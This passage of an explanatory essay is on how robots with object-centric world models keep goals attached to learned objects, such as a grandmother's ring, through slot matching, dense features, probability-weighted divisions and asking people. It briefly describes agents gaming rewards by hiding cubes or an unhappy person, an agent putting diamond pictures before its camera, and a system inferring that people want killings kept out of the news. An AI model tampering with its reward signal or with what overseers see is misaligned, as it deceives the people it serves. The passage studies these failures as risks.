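The model misread unfamiliar colours, treating orange as yellow and pink as purple. As a result, two different cubes could look the same to the agent, or one cube could seem to have different colours in the current picture and the goal. The agent succeeded 55.0% of the time with colours that neither it nor the model had seen in training.

Haramati and colleagues handled cubes that disappear by adding a penalty whenever a particle had no match. Without this penalty, the agent might have increased its reward by pushing cubes off the table or hiding them, just as the robot above could by hiding an unhappy person.

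Planners that work with slots have to match them too. Slots have no fixed order, so Spieler and colleagues pair the slots of a goal picture with the predicted slots in the way that minimizes the total distance. This corrects harmless reordering, but two identical cups could also swap places without changing the total distance. Comparing masks instead of slots lowered success at stacking blocks from 42% to 30%, because the background and large objects dominated the comparison.

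Objects that come and go are a further difficulty. Nishimoto and Matsubara (2026) write in *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* that most earlier agents of this kind can't handle them. Their agent pairs up its slots again at every step and predicts the reward from all of them together. It averaged 12.4 across eight first-person tasks, half of which had moving obstacles. The best competing agent, which doesn't divide scenes into objects, averaged 10.2. But the simulator supplied the reward, so the result doesn't show that a goal can stay attached to a learned object.

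### Stating goals without objects

If learned objects are unreliable, one option is to leave them out of the goal. A robot can keep a room at 20 degrees or a pot half full without deciding how many objects there are. It can also compare dense features of the current scene with those of a goal picture.

The evidence on how well this works is mixed. In tests by Nazirjonov and colleagues, a planner that used dense features was nearly as robust as one that used slots. In tests by Spieler and colleagues, a dense-feature planner failed all 50 attempts at each of four tasks, which required planning further ahead from limited training data.

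The strongest objection is that many values are about particular things. A picture of the ring on the table would match a picture of a copy in the same place equally well. Defining the goal by what the robot's sensors receive would not help either. De Blanc rejects this approach because a signal is only a stand-in for what people want, and the agent may manipulate it. Arbital gives the example of an agent that wants to see diamonds and puts pictures of them in front of its camera.

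### Keeping several divisions

A robot could instead keep several ways of dividing a scene into objects, give each a probability, and choose the action with the best average result. De Blanc similarly imagines programmers giving an agent many possible models and translating its goal into each one before switching it on. An update would then be less likely to leave the goal with nothing to refer to.

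However, the division with the most slots can dominate the average. Suppose the robot is 80% confident in a division that gives the grandmother and her grandson one slot each, and 20% confident in one that gives her ten slots and him one. It can raise her welfare by 1 or his by 2. Helping her has an average value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8, compared with 2 for helping him. The robot therefore helps her, although it is 80% sure that helping him would do more good. Scaling the totals to make them comparable could prevent this, but someone would have to choose the scale. Arbital recommends asking the programmers about competing matches rather than optimising for a mixture of them.

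### Anchoring an object in several ways

The robot could also identify the ring by its appearance, how it moves, its history and what people say about it. If an update changed the entry for its appearance, the robot could use the other information to help find the ring again. Arbital discusses two versions of this idea, in which a program searches a new model for whatever fits a description or looks for the cause of a set of labelled pictures. Causes can be ambiguous as well, since photographs labelled "ring" may all have been caused by a ring on a hand.

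Several kinds of evidence should work better than one for everyday changes, but they conflict in the cases where people most need an answer. If a jeweller melts and recasts a ring, the material matches but the history doesn't. Choosing how much weight to give each is therefore partly a choice about what the grandmother values.

### Asking people

She could make that choice herself if the robot asked her. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) argues that people and AI systems need to align their representations of a situation before they can align their values, and proposes that a system should at least show a user which representation it is using. The robot could outline what it counts as the ring before asking whether the ring is safe. Asking the family also made a large difference in the simulated home where a system had to learn who owned what.

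According to Arbital, the robot also has to identify whom to ask, and a new model might no longer contain "programmers" in the form the robot expects. The commenter's reply about relearning concepts seems adequate here, at least for a household whose members stay the same.

A more serious problem is that people can judge only what a system shows them. In Wentworth's example, an AI system asks someone to rank pictures of possible worlds. The person ranks a world lower if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but doesn't notice unreported killings. The system may conclude that she mainly wants such killings kept out of the news. The robot could make a similar mistake. If it had always represented the hand and ring as one thing, it would have no conflicting divisions to prompt it to ask the grandmother whether they were two.
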